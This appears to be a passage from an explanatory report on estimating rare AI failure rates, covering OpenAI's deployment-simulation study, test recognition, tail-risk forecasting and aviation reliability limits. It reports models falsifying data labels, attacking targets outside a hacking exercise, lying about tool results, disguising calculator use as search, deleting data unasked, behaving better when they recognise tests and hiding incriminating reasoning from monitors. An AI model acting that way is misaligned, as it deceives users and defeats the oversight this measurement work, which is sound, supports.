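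Small changes in the instructions can also change the rate a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on a model it released in September 2026, includes tests by two outside groups:

- Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, gave the model a simulated research task in which it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, it falsified none in 20,000.
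- The UK's AI Security Institute gave it difficult simulated hacking challenges, in which it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500.

Apollo's 20,000 clean runs rule out a misbehavior rate above 1 in 6,700 for that task with that explanation, but they set no limit on the rate for the tasks users will bring.

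### Why hard prompts do not give a rate

Developers often test a model on prompts chosen because they are likely to make it misbehave. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set, for example, is taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Such a set can show whether a new model handles known problems better than the old one, and it gives many chances to see failures that are rare in ordinary use. But, as OpenAI points out, the failure rate on these prompts is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

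The table shows how much the two can differ for GPT-5.4, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers.

| Type of disallowed reply | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use | Hard-prompt rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
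| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | 0 |

A developer can't estimate the failure rate in real use by dividing the failure rate on hard prompts by a fixed number such as 300. The ratio between the two rates varies twentyfold among the first four rows, and in the last two the model failed in real use without failing on any hard prompt. The developer would need to know both how often the model fails on each kind of prompt and how common that kind is in real use, and a collection of hard prompts provides only the first. For example, if a kind of prompt makes up 1 query in 10,000 and the model fails on 20% of them, it adds 2 failures per 100,000 queries.

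Williams and colleagues tried to convert the scores anyway by fitting a separate line for each category through the results of three earlier models. The lines predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 for non-violent crime, where the real figure was 11.4, and 0.1 for extremism, where it was 4.6.

### Replaying real conversations

Their alternative, called deployment simulation, takes its test inputs from recent use of the model that is about to be replaced. It has five steps:

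1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write fixed instructions for recognizing each kind, have another model apply them to every reply, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
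5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecasts.

Replayed conversations are close to a random sample of real use, so the rule of three and similar bounds apply to them. Testers also don't have to guess which situations will cause problems, and they can find rarer problems by replaying more conversations instead of writing more tests.

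The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine concerned conduct such as lying about a tool's results. They used existing data for the first three models, but for GPT-5.4 they froze their forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

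The team registered a first set of predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, which protects against adjusting the forecasts to fit the answers. But the team had not yet shown that the improved method could produce forecasts in time for a release decision.

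The conversations are not quite a random sample of all use, because the study left out business customers, programmers who use the models through their own software, people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files. Its rates hold for the remaining users, much as a trial's results hold for people who met its entry criteria.

### How accurate the forecasts were

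Williams and colleagues first checked whether the simulation correctly predicted which kinds of misbehavior would become more or less common. Hard prompts exist for nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%).

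There were only 13 cases, but in five of them the simulation was right and the hard prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, all five disagreements would favor the simulation about 1 time in 32. However, the cases are not fully independent. Three of the five concern extremism, where the hard prompts produced no failures with any model and so could not predict a change. Only four of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation got all four right, and the hard prompts got two right.

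In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true about 320 times per 100,000 replies and produced extremist content about 5 times. Any method that roughly identifies the common categories will therefore get a high correlation. Based on the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's correlation is about 0.88, and using GPT-5.2's rates as the prediction gives about 0.87.

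The study's main test compared the simulation with that baseline, the assumption that nothing would change. Each forecast received a larger penalty the less probable it had made the observed count. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was no lower (p = 0.66), so the prediction that it would beat the baseline failed. An earlier version of the analysis gave p = 0.20, partly because one of GPT-5.2's rates had been miscopied as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look worse. The simulation did better on average than the converted hard-prompt scores (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in those scores after seeing the outcomes and don't treat the result as confirmatory.

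When rates barely change, a forecast that assumes no change is hard to beat. Among the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation's prediction was closer than the old rate in eight. Its best result was for lying about tools, where it predicted 198 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 207, about three times GPT-5.2's rate of 65.

A developer can't know in advance which categories' rates will change. Someone comparing the GPT-5.4 forecasts with GPT-5.2's real rates would have expected eight categories to change by a factor of at least 1.5. Five moved in the expected direction, but harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking became more common when they were expected to become rarer. It is safer to simulate both models and compare the two simulations, as the researchers did when they judged direction, because a constant bias in the simulation then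 largely cancels out.

Five of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five underestimated how often the model would misbehave. A developer deciding whether a rate is tolerable should therefore allow a margin above the forecast.

### The calculator that looked like a search

The largest error concerned calculator hacking. ChatGPT can use a browser to search the web, and GPT-5.1 began using the browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

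The forecast came from replaying roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations. At the real rate, these should have contained about 70 cases, but the simulation produced about three, a gap too large to be due to chance.

Two other explanations remain. People may have used GPT-5.4 differently from GPT-5.2, making the old conversations the wrong test, or the simulation may not have reproduced the model's normal working conditions. To separate these explanations, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any gap between the rate in that replay and the real rate must come from the simulated environment, since the model and the conversations are the same. Any gap between GPT-5.4's rates on the two sets of replayed conversations comes from the change in conversations.

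The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main fault was generating replies with different software from that used to serve real users, a practice they have since changed. This is fairly good news, because engineers can repair a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do.

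An unfaithful environment also undermines the zero-failure calculation. With no cases in 200,000 replies, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 67,000. If the environment produces only one twenty-first of the real cases, the true limit is about 1 in 3,200. The test results alone can't show this, just as a drug trial's results can't show how many cases its doctors failed to record. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, a later model, OpenAI said that a new simulation had found no calculator hacking. That is reassuring only to the extent that the repaired simulation would have found the cases the earlier one missed.

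The people or models that judge the replies also make errors. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 replies and a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. The judge would flag about 11 replies per 100,000, ten of them harmless. Using the same judge before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but both could be far from the true rates.

### The rarest behavior that an audit can find

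Counting a known failure is easier than discovering a new one. Someone searching 700,000 conversations for unfamiliar misbehavior may overlook a case that appears only once. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automatic audit would recognize a new kind of misbehavior if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which allows a 0.5% chance of missing each one.

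The chance of seeing fewer than ten cases falls to 0.5% when the expected number of cases is 20. With about 700,000 conversations, that is a true rate of 20/700,000, or about 1 in 35,000 (0.00286%). The rule of three uses an expected number of only 3.

| What a clean result in 700,000 conversations excludes | Expected cases needed | Rate excluded | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion replies |
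|---|---|---|---|
| A known failure, with no case seen | 3 | 1 in 233,000 | 4,300 |
| One new kind of failure that an audit notices after ten cases | 15.7 | 1 in 45,000 | 22,400 |
| Any of up to ten new kinds | 20 | 1 in 35,000 | 28,600 |

The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. This supports a claim that none occurs more often than about once in 35,000 replies, provided the audit detects every new kind of misbehavior that appears ten times. The evidence that it does is thin. The researchers say their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have caught one behavior, calculator hacking, before release, but that behavior was fairly common and they already knew about it.

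Those 700,000 conversations took place after release. A simulation with only 200,000 conversations would have a threshold of 1 in 10,000 for new kinds of failure. OpenAI says its simulation can't measure known kinds that are rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is too rare for direct testing to find reliably. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including at least one case, and a 95% chance would take 30 million conversations. If the audit needs ten cases to notice a new kind of failure, the simulation would have to be several times larger. Yet a service with a billion conversations a day would have about 100 such failures daily. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, call ordinary sampling "highly inefficient" for such failures.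 In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), ordinary sampling with the same labeling budget as the paper's method found no cases of most of the rare failures studied. Both papers propose ways to estimate rates too low to measure by direct testing.

Developers can also monitor models after release, as regulators do with drugs. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures will appear only across the full range of real use. In Sheahan's method, a reasoning model reads users' responses to detect and diagnose failures. Like a spontaneous report about a drug, a user's complaint can point to a harm that nobody had thought to test for, but users won't complain about deception they never noticed.

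### Models that can recognize a test

A test of an AI model can mislead in the same way as an unblinded drug trial, because the model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. The failure rate then measures how the model behaves under observation, and collecting more test outputs will not turn it into an estimate of how the model behaves with users.

Williams and colleagues measured how easy it is to tell tests from real use by showing GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or a real user. It correctly labeled 98.9 to 100% of the runs from standard tests, depending on the type of test, and mislabeled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. The tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the mislabeled conversations came from users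 trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognize a test may not act on that recognition, so the researchers also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In tests of whether models deceive or cheat, GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it in 62 to 76% of the test runs and 0.12% of real conversations. Another model judged that such thoughts influenced GPT-5.2's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated conversations.

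Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem because real people wrote the prompts. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. On all three measures, the simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of real use. These results are the paper's best evidence for preferring simulation to standard tests, even where the simulation's forecasts were no better than the old model's rates.

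### Agents that use tools

Replaying a chat is simpler than replaying the work of an agent, a model that takes actions such as editing files or running programs. A coding task can involve hundreds of actions, each depending on the state of a computer system that has since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's researchers used another model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on roughly 120,000 coding tasks from their colleagues by showing a judge pairs of real and simulated records and asking which was real. At first the judge chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. After the simulator got a copy of the code from the time of the task, examples of past tool responses, read-only access to some services and the original record, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

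Later results are more mixed. The judge picked the simulated record 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, although the judge was a newer model and may have been better at spotting simulations. The simulation for GPT-5.6 predicted that it would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff used the model. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much for the figures to be comparable. A forecast is much less useful if nobody can check it, so a developer who improves the method should also rerun the old forecasts with it.

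OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6. A monitoring model rated the severity of each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, and level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan.

| | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at level 3 or higher | 73 (1 in 743) | 34 (1 in 1,600) |
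| Tasks flagged at level 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra had no level 4 cases, which by the rule of three excludes rates above about 1 in 18,000. If it did a million such tasks a day, it could still produce up to about 55 harmful plans. The limit also assumes that the monitor would recognize a harmful plan, but the monitor has only ever raised a level 4 flag by mistake or in artificial tests.

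The halving of level 3 flags is too large to be chance, but Astra might have behaved better because it seemed aware of a test more than three times as often as GPT-5.6 (last row of the table). In the original tasks, which several models had carried out, the rate of apparent test awareness was 0.76%. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation, but the check catches only awareness that a model writes down. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. Some of the missing flags could therefore be misbehavior that the monitor failed to recognize. This is less of a worry for blatant acts like deleting files, which the monitor can see directly, than for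 subtle ones like misreporting a result.

In Apollo Research's tests, references to being evaluated appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this, and because testing lasted only three days, Apollo said that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

### Estimates from outside the company

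Only a developer has its users' conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried a public substitute, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 called WildChat. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting their conversations be published. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they were based on recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor usually can't read a model's chain of thought either, and without it the average error for categories of misconduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

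An error that large would keep an auditor from judging whether a rate of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable, but the auditor could still use WildChat to notice that a failure has become ten times as common. WildChat may predict the behavior of other companies' models less well, because its users were all talking to OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues encourage other laboratories to measure how well public conversations predict the behavior of their own models, which would let outsiders compare companies on the same inputs.

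## Forecasting AI failures too rare to appear in tests

Each patient in a drug trial has one outcome, and researchers can't return a patient who stayed well to the starting point to find out how likely harm was. AI testers, however, can restart a model from the same state and send it the same input thousands of times. With access to the model's internal numbers, they can often calculate how likely a particular reply was even if it never appeared. They can therefore estimate a failure rate above zero from a test without failures, including for failures too rare for deployment simulation to catch.

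The calculation is simple because a model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. If a four-token reply has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, the model will give it 1 time in 10,000 on average. A tester who sampled replies and looked for this one would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

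### Asking the same question 10,000 times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harmful behavior testers can miss by checking only one reply per request. The study gave 313 harmful requests from a public test set, none disguised to get around refusals, to five small models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. Each model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, and then 10,000 times with random sampling. Another AI model judged which replies were harmful.

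| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counts toward the 74% if Llama-3.1-8B gives even one harmful reply in 10,000, so the figure does not mean that the model usually complies. The other 26% of requests are not necessarily safe, since the harm rate for each could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300.

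The judge's mistakes could inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to produce harm even with a model that never caused any. But Olmo-3-7B's 17.9% limits how common such errors can be. If the judge is about equally accurate with every model, false alarms alone could explain at most 18 points of Llama's 74%.

Most safety tests use far fewer replies. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging a prompt from one reply misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and it recommends at least three replies per prompt, or ten before a release decision. Ten replies are enough to find out how a model usually answers, but even if all ten are harmless, the harm rate for that prompt could still be as high as 26%.

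### Elicitation probability

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a random reply to a query shows a given behavior the query's elicitation probability. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, use it to define three kinds of risk for a model that will receive n queries:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
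- The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n replies shows the behavior.

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure. If 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

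The average elicitation probability over a random sample of queries estimates the model's overall failure rate. Suppose the average over 1,000 random queries is one in a million. At a billion queries a day, the model would then fail about 1,000 times a day. Someone who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures, and could have ruled out only failure rates above about 1 in 333 with 95% confidence.

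However, a few unusual queries can account for most of the true average. If one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of 50%, such queries add five failures per million queries, five times as many as all other queries combined. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of including none of them. The tester therefore needs to estimate the highest elicitation probabilities among queries that nobody has tried.

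### Extending a straight line

Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability tends to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. In an invented example, the highest is typically 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) among 100 queries and 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) among 1,000 queries, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Their forecast extends this pattern, shrinking the exponent by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries.

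| Queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 1 in 18 | Forecast |

To make the pattern a straight line, they convert each probability p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

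s(n) = A + B × ln n

They find A and B by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the result back into a probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples, gives a reason to expect a line. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For many distributions, the share of values above a threshold falls almost exponentially once the threshold is high enough, whatever the shape of the rest of the distribution. But some distributions have tails that fall more slowly or stop at a maximum. Even where the theory holds, a test of 1,000 queries may not reach far enough into the tail for the line to be straight.

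### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted lines to samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it gives a developer false confidence. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

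The average error was a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Those misses must mostly have involved tiny probabilities, because the average forecast was off by less than two percentage points. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000.

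These experiments covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants. All four models date from 2024, so the accuracy figures may not hold for current ones.

The researchers also mostly calculated the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information. This understates the danger, because a model can convey the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead drew 100 to 500 replies per query and counted those with useful instructions. The forecasts predicted 75% of the cases in which a later query had an elicitation probability above 50% but no test query did.

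In a third experiment, Jones and colleagues used ordinary instructions instead of attempts at misuse. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts, the instructions a business uses to set up a model for its customers, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. A model's choice between two written options is easy to measure, but it may be a poor guide to what the model does when it has real tools.

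### Kinds of input that the test leaves out

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same forecast on messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they fitted the line to 250 prompts, and their forecast for the worst of 2,050 others was about 60 times too low.

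Jones and colleagues had found mostly overestimates. One likely reason for the difference is that the same AI model, following the same instructions, wrote all their queries about each substance, so the test queries closely resembled the later ones. Messages from real users vary much more.

Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast error by source. Random variation among the ten highest scores usually makes the forecast too high. The forecast is too low when the tail falls more slowly than the fitted line or when the test is missing a dangerous kind of input. In one of their experiments, carefully optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, but a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. No method of fitting the line can correct this, because the scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about the attacks.

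They propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, and trained the model so that the forecast from the test matched the worst case in the deployment. When the task was to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. But training against a measurement can make it unreliable. The score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later on. They checked 8,064 longer replies from each of their larger models and found no leaks after training, against 388 before it. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the developer has to know which kinds of attack to include in the training.

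### Drawing from a model that fails more often

Calculating the probability of one sentence takes little compute, but most harms can take many forms. Counting harmful replies covers every form, but takes a lot of compute when such replies are rare. Importance sampling is a compromise in which the tester draws replies from a substitute model that fails much more often, then gives each harmful reply a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the substitute.

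Suppose a model has only three possible replies to a request, a refusal and two harmful ones:

| Reply | Original model | Substitute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | Not needed |
| Harmful reply A | 0.008% | 10% | 0.0008 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.002% | 40% | 0.00005 |

Among 100 replies from the substitute, about 10 will be A and 40 will be B. The estimated harm rate of the original model is

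(10 × 0.0008 + 40 × 0.00005) / 100 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. With 100 draws from the original model, the tester would probably have seen no harmful reply at all.

The method works badly if the substitute fails in different ways from the original. If the substitute gave reply A only 1 time in 1,000, then 100 draws would contain no A about 90% of the time. The estimate would then be about 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the true rate, and the tester could not detect the error from the draws. If A appeared once, the estimate would be about eight times too high. These errors average out over many repetitions, but a tester usually has only one estimate.

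Angell and colleagues make the substitute by adjusting the original model's internal activity as it runs, so that it refuses less often. They then blend the adjusted model with the original to keep the two from differing too much. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies, so 500 samples can measure a rate of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have. It also relies on a judge to recognize harm. Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. This concern is much more serious for an agent that can act on real systems than for text that stays in a laboratory.

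Angell and colleagues used their estimates to study how wording affects risk. They had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to get around refusals. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was 1 in 200 billion for the original wording and 1 in 670 for the worst rewording. The first figure is too small to check by counting, but the general pattern also appeared in direct sampling. When they drew 100 replies per request from Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original wordings produced at least one harmful reply, against 61% of the worst rewordings. An estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to users who word the same request differently.

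They also used their estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to predict how likely the rest were to include a high-risk one, and the predictions were accurate. But the split was random, so most requests had rewordings in both groups. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Some methods estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. If one reply in ten is longer than 1,000 words, one in ten of those is longer than 2,000, and one in ten of those is longer than 4,000, then one reply in 1,000 is longer than 4,000 words. At each step, the tester focuses on the inputs that passed to find some that pass the next. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies this idea to outputs with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, where plain sampling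 would take too much compute.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a similar chain to measure how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced excessively long replies. Their method needs only prompts and replies, and as few as 200 runs, so an outsider can use it. Because a random process assembled the prompts from tokens, the rates allow a comparison between models but, as Eshra and colleagues stress, do not estimate how often users would see the failure.

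Working in steps also requires a measure of how close a reply came to failing. Length can serve as that measure when the failure is defined by length, but an agent either tries to break into a website or doesn't, so that failure has no such measure.

### What current methods manage

The quality of importance sampling depends on how closely the substitute's failures resemble the original's. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PosteriorBench*, a November paper led by the research group Transluce, at a scale where the true answer was known. They drew a billion replies from a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 million for each of 20 real user prompts, and searched them for seven features that a computer can recognize exactly, such as a swear word, a Chinese character or a mention of goblins. Each of their 21 tasks pairs a prompt with a feature that appears in 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000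 replies.

None of the methods tested was both faithful to the original model and low in compute. The best low-compute methods, which choose instructions that bring out the feature, gave rates that were wrong by a factor of 20 to 90 on average. Training a copy of the model on genuine examples did best, with an average error of about a factor of four, but it took millions of runs.

Counting cases directly would have been more accurate with the same resources. Four million ordinary replies contain about 40 cases of a feature that appears in only 1 in 100,000 replies, enough to estimate its rate to within about a third. Substitutes for counting are meant for rarer failures, but nobody can count the true rates of those failures to check the estimates.

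Adjusting the model's internal activity, as Angell and colleagues did, worked for some features but not others. On 9 of the 21 tasks, it could not make the feature appear in even 10% of replies. The 10- to 20-fold saving may therefore apply to refusals, which developers train into a model and are fairly easy to weaken, but not to other behaviors. The more efficient methods also performed poorly on two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, and on harms that only an AI judge could recognize.

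When a substitute was close enough to the original for 960 draws to suffice, the median estimate was only about 7% too low. The other substitutes mostly underestimated the rate, often badly. To check which kind of substitute they have, testers need real examples of the failure, and for a very rare failure they usually have none.

### The comparison with liver warning signs

These forecasts resemble Hy's law, which predicts fatal liver injury from milder cases. Both estimate a rare harm from something more frequent, using a relation that researchers fitted to past cases. Hy's law uses a one-in-ten ratio taken from other drugs. Testers of an AI model have an advantage because they fit the line to that model's own scores. But the assumption that the line will stay straight beyond the test still rests on earlier experiments, mostly with models from 2024.

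The liver rule's assumption also has to hold over a smaller range, because the rule extrapolates a trial's result only tenfold. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on deployments up to 900 times as large as the test, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extending the line a millionfold. Unlike the rule of three, their method also gives no upper limit at a stated confidence.

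Hy's law can fail if a drug's own ratio is unusually high or its injuries occur without the warning sign, and forecasts for models can fail in similar ways. A model might misbehave only when a message contains a certain phrase or date, and show no sign of the behavior on other inputs. The highest test scores would then come from milder problems, so the forecast would describe only those problems.

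Repeating a test does not help if the model behaves better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Failures are also harder to forecast for agents, because an agent's next step depends on how other software responds, and the tester cannot calculate the probability of those responses from the model alone.

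## Judging when a clean test record is enough to release an AI system

Aircraft engineers ran into the limits of testing long before AI developers did. The best-known safety target in civil aviation allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Such a strict target is reasonable. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimate that a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and every aircraft has many critical systems. They and two NASA engineers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, concluded that no feasible amount of testing could show that a complex program meets such a target.

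### The limit for ordinary software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once in 10 billion hours. At that rate, the first failure would take about 1.14 million years on average with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher would require running the system about three times as long without a failure.

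Developers can extrapolate from the fall in a program's error rate as they fix bugs, but reaching a very low rate may still take impractically long. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the share of inputs that caused an error fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. A flight system that handles ten inputs a second would need a rate below about 3 in a million billion. If the trend continued, the program would reach that rate after 23 fixes, but the remaining bugs would by then cause errors so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

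Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and decide its output by majority vote. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two of them fail together within an hour is about 1 in 93 million. If they all fail on the same inputs, voting achieves nothing, and the chance is about 1 in 280. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. The same caution applies when a developer uses one AI model to monitor another. If a model misbehaves in 1 task in 10,000 and its monitor misses 1 case in 100, then 1 task in a million goes wrong unnoticed, provided the monitor's misses are unrelated to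 the model's faults.

Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple formula for someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t* hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of another billion clean hours, a tester would first have to watch a billion, which would take about 114,000 years.

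People usually do know more than that, such as how the developer's earlier programs performed, but this helps less than one might expect. Under a similar assumption of ignorance, if a method has produced *n* good programs out of *n*, the chance that the next will be good is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good programs, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next will fall short. The formula is crude, and a developer with evidence about why the method works can justify more confidence, but then very little of that confidence comes from the clean test.

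### Driverless cars

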